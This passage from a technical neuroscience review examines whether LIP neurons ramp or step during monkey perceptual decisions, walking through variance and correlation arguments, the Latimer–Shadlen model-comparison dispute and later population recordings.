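If the rate diffuses with no drift and no bounds, instead of jumping, the correlation is the same. The rate starts at 30, and in each millisecond it changes by an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 1/5. Independent variances add, so the variance after t milliseconds is t/5. The value at t₂ is the value at t₁ plus later changes that are unrelated to it, so the covariance is the variance at t₁, or t₁/5. The correlation is therefore √(t₁/t₂).

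| | Jumps up only | Jumps up or down | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate at 250 ms | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Variance at 125, 250 and 500 ms | 19, 25, 0 | 25, 50, 100 | 25, 50, 100 |
| Correlation between 125 and 250 ms | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Trials within 1 spike per second of 30 at 250 ms | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Trials above 40 at 250 ms | none | none | 8% |

The last two columns have the same means, variances and correlations at all times up to 500 milliseconds. They differ only in the full distribution of rates. At 250 milliseconds, half the stepping trials are still at 30 and a quarter are at each extreme, while the diffusion trials form a bell curve around 30.

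The match is exact only when up and down jumps are equally common, as they might be at 0% coherence, but it stays close when the imbalance is small. If 60% of the jumps go up, the mean climbs from 30 to 32 and the variance ends at 96 instead of 100, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real recordings. With strong motion, nearly all the jumps should go the same way, and the variance should rise and fall as in the first example.

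Even that rise and fall does not prove stepping. If a researcher keeps only the diffusion paths that are at 40 after 500 milliseconds, their mean, variance and correlations are exactly those of the neuron that always jumps up. Physiologists make a similar but looser selection whenever they sort trials by the monkey's choice.

The same problem occurs outside LIP. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* describes an attempt to classify single-trial dopamine signals that ramp when averaged across trials. A linear ramp best described about half of the trials and a step the other half, although further tests favoured ramps.

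### Estimating the variance of a hidden rate

Applying these calculations to a real neuron is difficult because its rate is hidden behind its spikes. Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, separated the two with the law of total variance. For the spike count N in a short window,

variance of N = variance of the expected count + average spiking variance

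The expected count is the hidden rate multiplied by the length of the window, so the first term on the right reflects differences in rate between trials. The second is the variance that would remain if the rate were the same every time. Churchland and colleagues assumed that this spiking variance is proportional to the mean count, with a constant φ for each neuron. Then

variance of the expected count = variance of N − φ × mean of N

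For a Poisson neuron φ is 1, but the team estimated φ separately for each neuron. They set it to the neuron's lowest ratio of variance to mean in any window, since a larger value would make the estimated variance negative in that window. The median φ across neurons was 0.46.

The team estimated the correlation between the hidden rates in two windows by dividing the covariance of the spike counts by the product of the corrected standard deviations. Spiking noise in one window should be unrelated to spiking noise in another, so the covariance reflects only the hidden rates and needs no correction.

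They applied the method to 70 LIP neurons and about 50,000 trials, in which monkeys chose among two or four targets and answered when ready. They subtracted from each count the average for the same combination of neuron, motion strength, direction and number of targets, so that differences between these averages could not inflate the variance.

The variance of the hidden rate rose linearly from about 170 milliseconds after the motion began. It rose even at 0% coherence, and about equally fast with two targets and with four. The correlations between windows weakened as the windows moved apart, and for windows a fixed distance apart, they were stronger later in the trial. The formula √(t₁/t₂) has both properties. For times 100 milliseconds apart, it gives 0.71 at 100 and 200 milliseconds and 0.89 at 400 and 500.

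The variance dropped steeply just before the monkey looked at the target in the response field. When the monkey chose the opposite target, the variance stayed roughly level until the eye movement. This fits the simulation by Mazurek and colleagues, in which only the winning total stops at a fixed height.

These results count against two other explanations of the averaged ramp. One is that the rate climbs in a straight line whose slope varies from trial to trial. The variance would then grow with the square of time, and the correlations would all be close to 1. The other is urgency gating with no memory, in which the neuron multiplies fresh evidence by a steadily growing factor and stores none of it. The variance would again grow with the square of time, but the correlations would be close to 0.

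Models other than diffusion also survived the test. Churchland and colleagues simulated a network that represents the probability of each direction of motion, and another in which competing pools of neurons excite themselves and suppress each other until one wins. Early in the decision, both gave much the same variances and correlations as diffusion. The derivation above proves that a neuron that steps up or down with equal chance would do so too.

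### The test against steps

Churchland and colleagues tested one kind of step, in which a neuron is always in either a low or a high state. They used trials at 0% coherence that ended in a choice of the target in the response field. Spike counts from the start of the decision represented the low state, and counts from just before the eye movement represented the high state. The team mixed the two in whatever proportion reproduced the average rate at each moment, then calculated the variance of the mixture. In all 600 simulated mixtures, this variance was higher than the real variance in every window after the first, so they rejected the model for these trials.

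This is good evidence against a single jump from the starting rate to the rate just before the movement. How far it reaches depends on the height of the jump. If L is the low rate, H the high rate and m the average, the variance of the mixture is

(m − L) × (H − m)

With L = 30, H = 40 and m = 35, this gives 25, as before. But suppose the neuron jumps to 40 during the decision and then climbs to 60 as the eye movement approaches. A researcher who took 60 as the high state would predict a variance of 5 × 25 = 125, find that the real variance was far lower, and wrongly conclude that the neuron had not jumped. The team also could not run the test on choices of the opposite target, because the neurons do not reach a common level before those choices.

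Another result from the same recordings is harder to reconcile with steps. The variance rose in a straight line over time at each motion strength and direction. If firing rates jumped, the curve should bend over when motion is strong, because most jumps would go the same way. But the early part of such a curve is nearly straight, and trials with strong motion end early, so the bend might not show up in the data.

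### How much depends on the spiking noise

The rate variance that Churchland and colleagues wanted to measure is small compared with the spiking noise. In the example with jumps in both directions, the rate has a variance of 50 at 250 milliseconds. In a 60-millisecond window, this adds only 50 × 0.06² = 0.18 to the variance of the count, while spiking noise with φ at 0.46 adds 0.83. If φ rose from 0.46 to 0.56 during the decision, the spiking noise would grow by 0.18, and the method would show a false rise in rate variance as large as the real one.

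Churchland and colleagues listed three assumptions: that spiking variance is proportional to the mean count, that the constant of proportionality, φ, stays fixed for each neuron, and that the lowest variance-to-mean ratio in the data is a usable estimate of φ. They called the third "truly suspect". But when the average rate changes little, an error in a fixed φ mostly shifts the whole curve up or down. φ would have to change over time in a specific way to create the straight rise. The rise also remained when they compared subsets of the data with matched firing rates.

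Later work has confirmed their doubt about the estimate. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, simulated neurons with a known φ and found that the lowest-ratio method can overestimate or underestimate φ, depending on the window length and the firing rate. Their own method compares counts in windows of two lengths and assumes that the rate changes little within a window.

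The assumption that φ stays fixed matters more for the shape of the curve. Fayaz, Fakharian and Ghazizadeh (2022), in *Stimulus presentation can enhance spiking irregularity across subcortical and cortical regions*, show that when φ changes, the method of Churchland and colleagues can produce spurious changes in rate variance. They found that φ changed after a stimulus in several brain areas. In LIP, however, Aghamohammadi and colleagues found no significant difference in φ between the period before the motion and the decision period. The rise in variance is therefore more likely to be real, though φ could still change within the decision period.

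### Following single trials with several neurons

The diffusion model and the model with steps in both directions predict the same variance and correlation, so better estimates of these would not distinguish the models. The distribution of the hidden rate would, but spiking noise obscures it. For a Poisson neuron in the example, a 60-millisecond window at 250 milliseconds contains no spikes on 18.1% of trials under either model, and exactly one spike on 29.4% of trials if the neuron steps and 29.3% if its rate diffuses. Researchers therefore have to use the whole sequence of spikes on each trial, as Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) did in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, or record several neurons at once.

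Anil Bollimunta, Douglas Totten and Jochen Ditterich took the second route in *Neural Dynamics of Choice* (2012). They recorded from several decision-related LIP neurons at once while monkeys made perceptual decisions, to follow the activity during individual decisions. Ten neurons with independent spiking noise give an estimate about three times as precise as one neuron. They found that LIP neurons typically changed their firing rates gradually within a single decision, as accumulation predicts. On some trials the activity first resembled the pattern for one choice and then moved to the pattern for the other, which they interpreted as a change of mind.

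This was more direct evidence for ramping than any average over trials. But combining neurons is also averaging. If ten neurons each jump once, at different moments in the same trial, their combined rate climbs in ten small steps, and spiking noise would make that climb look smooth.

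## Ramps against steps: the statistical contest over single trials

Latimer and colleagues analyzed single trials one neuron at a time, using the timing of every spike. They wrote a ramping model and a stepping model of a spike train, fitted both to each of 40 LIP neurons, and compared how well the models accounted for the recorded spikes. The stepping model did better for 31 neurons. The dispute that followed was partly about monkeys and tasks, but the most damaging objection concerned a technical choice in the ramping model.

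### The two models

In both models, a hidden firing rate changes randomly during the trial, and the neuron produces spikes as a Poisson process at that rate. The models differ only in how the hidden rate changes.

In the ramping model, the rate depends on a running total x that follows a drift-diffusion process. Latimer (2015), in *Statistical approaches for unraveling the neural code in the visual system*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, updates the total every 10 milliseconds:

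x(next) = x(now) + β + noise

The drift β takes one of five values: for strong or weak motion towards the response field, strong or weak motion away from it, and no coherent motion. The noise is Gaussian with variance ω². The firing rate, in spikes per second, is

rate = log(1 + e^(γx))

With γ = 40, a total of x = 0.5 gives a rate of 20 and x = 1 gives a rate of 40, so for positive totals the formula is almost the same as γx. A total of −0.1 gives a rate of 0.02, because the formula keeps the rate from going negative. Once x reaches the bound at 1, the rate stays at γ for the rest of the trial, but x has no lower bound.

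In the stepping model, every trial starts at the same middle rate. The rate then jumps once, to a fixed high or low rate, unless the trial ends first. The motion affects when the jump comes and which way it goes, but not the three rates. Latimer chose a family of distributions for the jump times that can closely resemble the times when a diffusion process reaches its bound. Otherwise, one model might have fit the data better merely because its decision times had a more realistic spread.

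Calculating the probability of a spike train means averaging over all the hidden paths that could have produced it. This average has no exact formula in the ramping model, so Latimer and colleagues used random sampling, which also gave them a range of plausible parameter values for each neuron instead of a single best fit.

### Scoring the models

The stepping model has 14 adjustable parameters and the ramping model has 8, so a better raw fit could simply reflect greater flexibility. Latimer and colleagues used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. It starts from the deviance,

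D(θ) = −2 log p(spikes | θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and a smaller deviance means a better fit. Write D(θ̄) for the deviance at the average of the plausible parameter sets and D̄ for the average deviance over all of them. Then

p_D = D̄ − D(θ̄)

DIC = D(θ̄) + 2p_D

p_D estimates how many parameters the model effectively uses. If the data constrain many parameters only loosely, the plausible parameter sets vary widely, many of them fit worse than the set of average values, and p_D is large.

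Suppose the ramping model has a deviance of 2,000 at its average parameters and a p_D of 8, while the stepping model has 1,970 and 14. Their DICs are 2,016 and 1,998. The stepping model still has the lower score, but the penalty reduces the difference from 30 to 18. Latimer and colleagues follow a common convention and treat a difference of more than 10 as strong support. Without any penalty, a difference of 10 would mean that one model made the recorded spikes about 150 times more probable than the other.

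### Results for 40 neurons

The monkeys watched the dots for between half a second and one second, then had to wait another half second before responding. Latimer and colleagues started with 80 neurons from two monkeys and kept the 40 whose spike counts best distinguished the two choices. They analysed the spikes from 200 milliseconds after the motion began to 200 milliseconds after it ended. On average, each neuron contributed 385 trials with 12 spikes per trial. The models received the spikes and the motion level but not the monkeys' choices.

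Of the 31 neurons that favoured stepping, 25 did so strongly, while 6 of the other 9 strongly favoured ramping. The median difference in DIC favoured stepping by 22. An alternative score, the Bayes factor, favoured the same model as DIC for all but three neurons, and Latimer found a similar split when the analysis began 20 or 40 milliseconds earlier or 20 milliseconds later.

The fitted stepping model also reproduced the mean firing rates better, accounting for 94% of their variation across time and motion levels, against 78% for the ramping model. For the variance of the spike counts, stepping accounted for 40% and ramping scored −49%, which means that the ramping model predicted the variance worse than a constant would have. It did especially badly when strong motion pointed away from the response field, because the real variance fell during these trials but the model's did not.

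When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials by the moment at which the stepping model placed the jump, the average firing rate changed abruptly at that moment and was flat on either side. This is weaker evidence for stepping than it looks, because an apparent step also emerged when they did the same with a simulated neuron that ramped. The stepping model puts its jump where the spikes happen to change most, so lining up trials on that point produces a sharp change even in ramping data.

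The inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of spikes did, but this isn't evidence of a jump, because ramping could produce the same result. In an accumulator, late activity reflects more of the evidence than early activity does, so a count that weights all spikes equally discards information.

### Model recovery

Model recovery means simulating data from each candidate model and checking that the method identifies the model that generated the data. Latimer simulated 40 neurons from each model, using the parameters fitted to the real neurons and the same numbers of trials.

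| Neurons | Strong support for stepping | No strong support | Strong support for ramping | Median DIC difference (positive favours stepping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated stepping neurons | 40 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| 40 simulated ramping neurons | 0 | 9 | 31 | −20 |
| 40 real neurons | 25 | 9 | 6 | 22 |

In simulations, the method never strongly supported the wrong model. It weakly favoured stepping for 3 of the 40 simulated ramping neurons, far too few for such errors to explain why it favoured stepping for 31 of the 40 real neurons. If every real neuron either ramped or stepped exactly as the equations describe, this would be good evidence that most of them step.

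The last column gives a reason to doubt that condition. Data from simulated stepping neurons favoured the stepping model by a median of 121, while data from the real neurons favoured it by only 22. If the real neurons followed the fitted stepping model, the margin should have been far larger. They may be a mixture of the two types, or they may do something that neither model describes.

### Objections from behaviour and earlier recordings

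Shadlen, Kiani and eight colleagues criticised the study in 2016 in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*. The group, which included several researchers who had made the earlier LIP recordings, argued that steps in LIP could mean one of two things, and that earlier experiments contradict both.

In Roitman and Shadlen's recordings from a reaction-time task, the average firing rate of LIP neurons on slow trials changed gradually throughout the decision. If the neurons had jumped only when the decision was complete, merely reporting its outcome, the rate should have stayed at its middle level until just before the eye movement.

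Alternatively, the jumps might be part of the decision itself, with different neurons jumping at different times so that the whole population ramps. Shadlen and colleagues argue against this by citing experiments in which a sequence of shapes, each worth a different amount of evidence, replaced the moving dots. LIP firing rates went up or down after each shape according to its value. If each neuron could jump only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, because more neurons would already have jumped. For example, if a quarter of the remaining neurons jumped after each shape, only 42% could still respond to the fourth. Shadlen and colleagues report no decline in the effect of later shapes.

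This is strong evidence against a single jump in the shapes task. It does not rule out several smaller jumps on each trial, and evidence that arrives in separate packets might cause changes that continuous motion does not. The results also come from a different task. Shadlen and colleagues accept that LIP neurons can step when a monkey quickly plans an eye movement to a visible target, so the dynamics may depend on what the animal is doing.

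Their next objection is that the monkeys in the new study may have integrated evidence only briefly. The animals could not respond when ready, and the monkey whose behaviour the critics examined did not become more accurate with longer viewing over the range tested. From the same monkey's later behaviour, Shadlen and colleagues estimated a median integration time of about 250 milliseconds. For the data that accompanied the recordings, where the monkey was less accurate, they estimated that integration could have lasted anywhere from about 70 to 310 milliseconds, or that the monkey might have waited for a single extreme sample. Accumulation that lasts only 70 milliseconds is hard to distinguish from a step.

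If a monkey needs only 250 milliseconds of a one-second display, it can start accumulating at different times on different trials. The ramping model assumes that the accumulated total drifts from the start of the analysed period on every trial, whereas the stepping model allows a jump at any time. Suppose a neuron stays at 20 spikes per second for 400 milliseconds, climbs to 40 over the next 200, and stays there. The stepping model can put a jump in the middle of the climb and fit the rest of the trial. The ramping model needs noise to hold the total steady for 400 milliseconds and then push it up, so it could fit the data worse than the stepping model even though the neuron ramps.

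Latimer and colleagues had also tested the two models on data from Roitman and Shadlen's reaction-time task, whose recordings contain little activity from after the decision. The stepping model was the better fit for 12 of 16 neurons. Shadlen and colleagues replied that these 16 came from a set of 54, and that only 10 of the 16 showed the kind of ramping in question. Four of those 10 favoured the ramping model. Removing a single neuron also reduced stepping's average DIC advantage from about 19 to about 10. But Latimer and colleagues had selected the 16 because each had at least eight sufficiently long trials at every level and direction of motion, which is the amount of data the method needs.

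Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016) that the objections were interesting but "not germane". They had found that stepping described the spike trains of most neurons better than diffusion to a bound did, and they said that the critics were attacking conclusions the original paper had not drawn. This is a fair answer to the evidence from other tasks, which cannot change how well the two models fit these spike trains, but a weaker one to the objection about starting times, which concerns the comparison itself. The original paper's title also claims more than a better fit, since it says that spike trains "reveal discrete steps".

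The original paper's conclusions were more cautious than its title. Latimer and colleagues wrote that the brain might implement accumulation through random steps, with different neurons jumping at different times, or that neurons elsewhere might accumulate evidence while LIP registers the result. In either case, the behavioural claim that monkeys integrate evidence could be true even if no LIP neuron ramps.

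### Spikes that the ramping model could not explain

Zylberberg and Shadlen then developed an objection that the earlier criticism had mentioned only in passing. The ramping model has an upper bound that holds a high rate steady, but nothing to hold a falling rate above zero. When strong motion points away from the response field, the model's accumulated total keeps falling, so the predicted rate goes to almost zero. Real LIP neurons drop quickly to about 10 spikes per second and stay there.

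The accumulation account easily explains the low plateau. In the race that Mazurek and colleagues simulated, each pool has only an upper threshold, and when one pool wins, the other stops accumulating and stays at whatever firing rate it has reached. Latimer and colleagues followed this account in leaving out a lower bound, but they fitted one neuron at a time, so their model had no opposing pool to stop the accumulation.

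The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second during the last half second of a trial and produces the expected five spikes. For a Poisson neuron, the log-likelihood under a rate of 10 exceeds that under a rate of 1 by

5 × log(10/1) − (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 7.0

This adds 14 to the deviance of the model with the lower rate. A single trial could therefore raise the ramping model's deviance by more than the 10 points that count as strong support. The decision may have ended long before these late spikes, so they are weak evidence about whether the rate had ramped or jumped. Zylberberg and Shadlen note that decisions about strong motion can take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, while the analysed spike trains lasted 500 to 1,000.

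In practice, the fitting procedure would avoid a penalty that large by choosing a less negative drift, but this creates other errors. When Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated the ramping model with its published parameters, the total reached the upper bound on more than 20% of the trials with strong motion in the opposite direction. The model produced an apparent plateau by mixing high and low rates.

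This would also distort the variance, as a simple mixture shows. If the rate is 40 spikes per second on 20% of trials and 2 on the rest, the mean is 9.6, close to the real plateau. The variance of the rate across trials is 0.2 × 0.8 × 38², or 231, but would be zero if every trial stayed at 9.6. In the 25-millisecond windows that Latimer and colleagues used, the mixture would raise the variance of the spike count by about 60%. So the ramping model's poor match to the variance, which had looked like separate evidence for steps, may have the same cause as its poor DIC.

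Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this explanation by simulating neurons from the original ramping model and running the original software on the results. The software identified ramping in all but one case. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates and ran the software again. The neurons still followed the same ramps from a higher base, but the comparison now strongly favoured stepping.

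This also explains why model recovery had not revealed the problem. Latimer had generated the test data from the same ramping model, which produces almost no late spikes when motion points the other way, so the data lacked the feature that put the model at a disadvantage in real recordings. Model recovery can show that a method separates two models when one of them is exactly right, but not what happens when both are wrong in some respect.

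The next test used the original results. If late spikes caused the bias, it should be weaker in neurons that fall almost silent after a decision for the other target. The fitted low rate was under 2 spikes per second in 9 of the 40 neurons, and 5 of those 9 were classified as ramping, compared with 4 of the other 31. If the low rate were unrelated to the classification, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Still, the 9 neurons might differ from the others in some other way that makes them more likely to ramp.

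The third test used the 16 neurons from the reaction-time task. For each one, Zylberberg and Shadlen deleted spikes at random, at about the neuron's own low rate, which removed most of the late spikes but kept the shape of the changes in firing. Five neurons switched from the stepping model to the ramping model and one switched the other way, which left eight neurons for each model. Deleting spikes discards information, so a few of these changes may be due to chance.

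Together, the tests are convincing evidence that the original comparison was biased, but they don't show that the neurons ramp. Zylberberg and Shadlen did not build a corrected ramping model. They acknowledged that doing so is difficult because the modeller has to decide what stops a falling rate and at what level.

### Giving the ramping model a baseline

Latimer, Huk and Pillow fitted ramping models with a lower limit in *No cause for pause* (2017). In a direct comparison between the stepping model and a ramping model with a baseline, each better described roughly half of the neurons. Both sides now agreed on an even split, and the original result of 31 to 9 had depended on the missing baseline.

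The 2017 paper also defends part of the original conclusion. The stepping model still did better when the team fitted the models to only an early part of each trial. If its advantage came entirely from spikes long after the decision, cutting those spikes should have removed it. But when motion is strong, even an early window can include a good deal of activity from after the decision, so this test does not fully isolate the period when the monkey is deciding.

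Latimer and colleagues also found that many of the neurons whose classification changed did not have the classic ramps in their averaged firing rates. They therefore cautioned against reading too much into ramping's gains. But the finding also weakens the original count. The team had selected neurons because their firing distinguished the two choices, which a neuron can do without ramping on average. If some of the 40 never showed the pattern that the accumulation account is meant to explain, classifying them as steppers or rampers does little to test that account.

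The same paper reports that the correlation between firing rates at different times did not reliably distinguish ramping from stepping in these recordings. This is expected, since diffusion and two-way steps both predict a correlation of √(t₁/t₂).

David Zoltowski, Latimer, Pillow and others compared the models more fully in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019). They first examined another assumption shared by both original models, that spiking follows a Poisson process. Real LIP neurons seem to fire more regularly than this. With more realistic spiking in both models, stepping still fitted more neurons than ramping did, so the Poisson assumption alone had not produced the original result.

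They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a compressive nonlinearity, so the firing rate rises less and less as the running total grows. The extended model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. They found a similar pattern in further data sets and concluded that each model describes a substantial share of LIP neurons.

But the extended ramping model can look a lot like a stepping model. With a compressive nonlinearity, a total that climbs steadily can produce a firing rate that rises quickly and then levels off. For many neurons, the fitted model also had very noisy diffusion. In Latimer's original fits, the total started at 0.45 on average, the bound was 1, and the noise variance averaged 0.0051 per 10 milliseconds. At that level, noise alone takes about 600 milliseconds to move the total by a typical distance of 0.55. If the variance were ten times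 larger, it would take about 60 milliseconds. A neuron firing at 30 spikes per second produces about two spikes in that time, too few to distinguish the climb from a jump on a single trial.

Zoltowski and colleagues therefore suggest that ramping and stepping may be less distinct than they sound. The comparison can classify a neuron as ramping even if its firing rate lacks the gradual climb that physiologists had expected from averaged rates.

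### Small mismatches can reverse the ranking

The missing baseline was one mismatch between the equations and the neurons. There could be others that nobody has looked for, and they could favour either model. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* refers to simulations in which the true process was known and changing the assumed sampling distributions was enough to produce the opposite classification.

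Suppose a neuron really does step, but after an upward jump it fires at 30 spikes per second on half the trials and at 50 on the other half, perhaps because the monkey's alertness varies. The stepping model allows only one high rate, and its best fit is 40. If half a second of each trial remains after the jump, the spike count in that period varies more from trial to trial than the model predicts. The stepping model's log-likelihood is then about 0.24 units lower per trial than that of a model that allows both rates. Over 100 such trials, this adds 48 to its deviance, nearly five times the threshold for strong support.

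A ramping model would not describe this neuron correctly either, but it allows rates between the starting level and the bound, so it could recover some of the lost fit. Whether it fit better than the stepping model would depend on details unrelated to whether the rate jumps. A neuron whose hidden rate clearly steps could therefore still be classified as ramping.

Collecting more trials does not help with this kind of error. The loss from a mismatch grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the threshold stays at 10. With enough data, a comparison between two imperfect models will nearly always yield strong support for one of them. The DIC penalizes needless flexibility but does not correct for a wrong assumption.

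Researchers can also test a prediction that differs between ramps and steps but depends less on the exact equations. The dopamine study, whose comparison of ramps and steps ended in an even split, used the time at which the signal crossed a threshold before the animal moved. A signal that jumps from a low to a high level crosses every threshold in between at the same moment, while a ramping signal crosses low thresholds earlier than high ones. Varying the threshold can therefore help distinguish the two, even if the ramp is not straight or its noise is not Gaussian. This works for a dopamine signal that researchers can follow continuously, but it is much harder to apply to the spikes of a single LIP neuron.

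### When neither candidate may be right

Every comparison in this dispute ranked two specific sets of equations. The result would apply to ramping and stepping in general only if other reasonable versions of the equations gave the same ranking, and one change to the ramping model turned a 31 to 9 result into an even split. The later versions also leave out part of the accumulation account. Zylberberg and Shadlen expect a losing neuron's firing rate to end at a level that varies from trial to trial, depending on when the other pool wins, but the constant baseline in these versions makes every falling rate end at the same level.

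A ranking also does not show whether the better model is correct, or even whether it fits the data well. In the original study, the stepping model accounted for only 40% of the variation in the spike-count variance (uncertainty range 9% to 45%). This was much better than the ramping model but left most of the pattern unexplained. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, Chandramouli Chandrasekaran, a neuroscientist at Boston University, compares the problem to seeing a moving car and having to guess what is happening under the hood.

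A more recent approach avoids choosing between two fixed models. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (2021) describes the hidden state as something like a ball rolling over a landscape while noise pushes it around. Ramping corresponds to a straight slope towards one choice, and stepping to a hollow between two barriers, where the ball stays until noise carries it over one of them. The method estimates the shape of the landscape from the spikes, so it can also find shapes between these two or unlike either. On simulated spikes, it recovered both the slope and the barriers. This is again a test of model recovery, but with a much wider range of possible answers.

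*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) reports a flexible model of the hidden firing rate in a region that helps prepare movements, and checks how well the model fits in absolute terms. The model explained a median of 28% of the variation in spike times on single trials in one monkey and 20% in the other. Spiking noise keeps any model of the firing rate from reaching 100%, so the researchers estimated that noise by a separate method and compared it with the variation the model left unexplained. Across neurons the two were closely related, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.73. The correlations should have been weaker if the model had missed a large part of the change in firing rates, and had missed more of it in some neurons than in others.

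## Recording many neurons during one decision

One LIP neuron fires too few spikes in a trial to show whether its rate ramps or steps. Pooling neurons that carry the same signal reduces the noise, but in LIP such neurons are hard to record together. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that response fields in LIP have little or no anatomical order, so neighbouring neurons may respond to quite different places. Neuropixels probes, which carry hundreds of recording contacts on one shank, sample so many neurons that several usually have response fields covering the same target.

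In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used these probes in two monkeys. Over eight sessions, they recorded 1,084 LIP neurons, between 54 and 203 at a time, while the monkeys performed 17,826 trials of the reaction-time task. The team included Shadlen and Zylberberg, who had criticised the evidence for stepping in single neurons.

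### Turning a population into one signal

To look for a single number that could serve as the decision variable, Steinemann and colleagues gave each neuron a fixed weight and added up the weighted activity at every moment:

S(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + wₙrₙ(t)

Here r₁(t) is the activity of the first neuron at time t and w₁ is its weight. If each neuron's activity is one axis of a space, a set of weights defines a direction in that space, and S(t) measures how far the population's activity has moved along it. Two sets of weights can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

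The team chose the weights in several ways, one of which was to fit a ramp. For each trial that ended in a choice of the left target, they drew a straight line from −1 at 200 milliseconds after the motion began to +1 at 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. They then used regression to find the weights that brought S(t) closest to these lines. The recordings came from the right hemisphere, where many neurons respond to targets on the left.

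A second set of weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activity varies most. The analysis used the average firing rates for each motion strength and direction, and was not set up to look for a ramp or a choice. The first component accounted for 44% of the variation.

The third method assigned weights without fitting. In a separate task, the monkeys looked at targets in various places, and the team identified the neurons that responded to the place where the left target would appear. These 152 target neurons made up 9% to 21% of the neurons in each session. The method gave them all the same weight and gave the rest zero.

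All three methods produced similar signals on individual trials, and their averages looked like the classic LIP ramps. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that this agreement was partly built in, because the ramp weights were designed to find activity that target neurons were already known to show. Steinemann and colleagues replied that the target neurons were a small minority, that they had identified them in a different task, and that a ramp in the average does not guarantee diffusion on single trials. The reply is right, but a jump that all the neurons made together would also appear in all three signals. The agreement therefore shows that the population has a prominent signal related to the decision, but not whether that signal diffuses or jumps on single trials.

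Two decoders, statistical models that predict behaviour from neural activity, support the use of a single direction. The first, trained to predict the choice from activity at 450 milliseconds, did nearly as well at other times as decoders trained separately for each time. The second was trained only to predict whether an eye movement to the left target would occur within 150 milliseconds, yet its weights predicted the choice almost as accurately. The claim is only that one direction is enough to describe the decision variable. LIP activity as a whole had more dimensions, with an effective number of 4.4 by a standard measure.

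### Variance and correlation across trials

To test for diffusion, Steinemann and colleagues measured the ramp-fitted signal in 5,927 trials with 0% or 3.2% coherence, using six consecutive windows of 51 milliseconds, starting 200 milliseconds after the motion began. They subtracted both the average for each motion condition and each trial's value at 200 milliseconds.

The variance across trials rose over time, but less steeply towards the end. The team attributes the slowing to the decision bound and the limited range of firing rates, and their simulations of a bounded accumulator show a similar flattening. The correlations between time windows also changed with time and with the gap between windows, as diffusion predicts. Churchland and colleagues had found the same pattern in single neurons.

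This comparison improves on earlier ones by accounting for smoothing. For ideal diffusion, the formula √(t₁/t₂) gives a correlation of 0.58 between the centres of the first two windows, which are 26 and 77 milliseconds after integration starts. Averaging within each window raises the expected correlation to 0.75.

The analysis also has a free parameter, φ, which is not the spiking-noise constant that Churchland and colleagues called φ. Here it is the share of the measured variance that the team attributes to diffusion, as opposed to spiking and other noise. Noise inflates the variances but not the covariances, so it lowers every correlation. Multiplying the variances by φ divides every correlation by φ:

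corrected correlation = measured correlation / φ

If φ is 0.67, a measured correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.75. The team chose the value of φ that brought the correlations closest to the theory, so their overall level matches partly because of the fit. The way the correlations change with time and with the gap between windows is a stronger test, because a single value of φ cannot create that pattern.

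A single φ also assumes that noise makes up the same share of the variance in every window. If the noise stays constant while diffusion grows, the noise's share must shrink. Noise that accounts for half of the variance in the first window would account for 6% in the sixth.

Subtracting each trial's starting value makes the variance test easier to pass. Once that value is removed, the variance of a signal that fluctuates slowly around a fixed level, with a correlation time of about a second, also grows almost linearly for the first 300 milliseconds. The signal's relationship to behaviour is therefore more informative than its variance alone.

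### Predicting the choice and its time

If S(t) approximates the decision variable, its random fluctuations should predict the monkey's choices and reaction times. Steinemann and colleagues looked at trials with at most 6.4% coherence and a reaction time of at least 670 milliseconds. They used the signal from 200 to 550 milliseconds, so the last sample came at least 120 milliseconds before the monkey responded. After removing the effects of motion strength and direction, they found that a higher signal was associated with a greater chance of a left choice and, among left choices, a shorter reaction time. Both relationships grew stronger as the trial went on.

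An accumulator's value at 550 milliseconds already contains everything it had accumulated by 400 milliseconds, so once the later value is known, the earlier one should not improve predictions of behaviour. The team also tested for this effect, called mediation, by adding the value at 550 milliseconds to the statistical model. The predictive power of the earlier values fell sharply, and the reduction was statistically significant in 47 of the 48 comparisons, which covered three signals, two measures of behaviour and eight sessions.

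Even so, the earlier values kept some predictive power. The team found a similar effect when they simulated accumulators observed through only a few noisy, weakly correlated neurons. When measurements are noisy, an earlier one can still improve a prediction based on a later one, even if knowing the later hidden total would make the earlier total redundant.

Two controls rule out simple artefacts. Randomly reassigning the weights among neurons nearly abolished the relationship with behaviour, and so did pairing each trial's neural activity with behaviour from another trial. The average activity of the target neurons alone also accounted for the predictive power of earlier signals from the whole population, almost as well as later signals from the whole population did.

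The reviewers asked for weaker causal language because the team had not manipulated the neural activity. The results are good evidence for a claim about what the activity represents on single trials, which firing rates averaged across trials could not support.

### What a shared jump would produce

Steinemann and colleagues concluded that the averaged ramps arise from drift-diffusion on single trials. This conclusion requires ruling out the possibility that the whole population jumps together. The earlier proof about single neurons also applies here. A signal that jumps once, up or down with equal chance, can have exactly the same variance and correlations as diffusion. Smoothing cannot make these statistics differ, because the variance and correlations of a smoothed signal depend only on those of the original.

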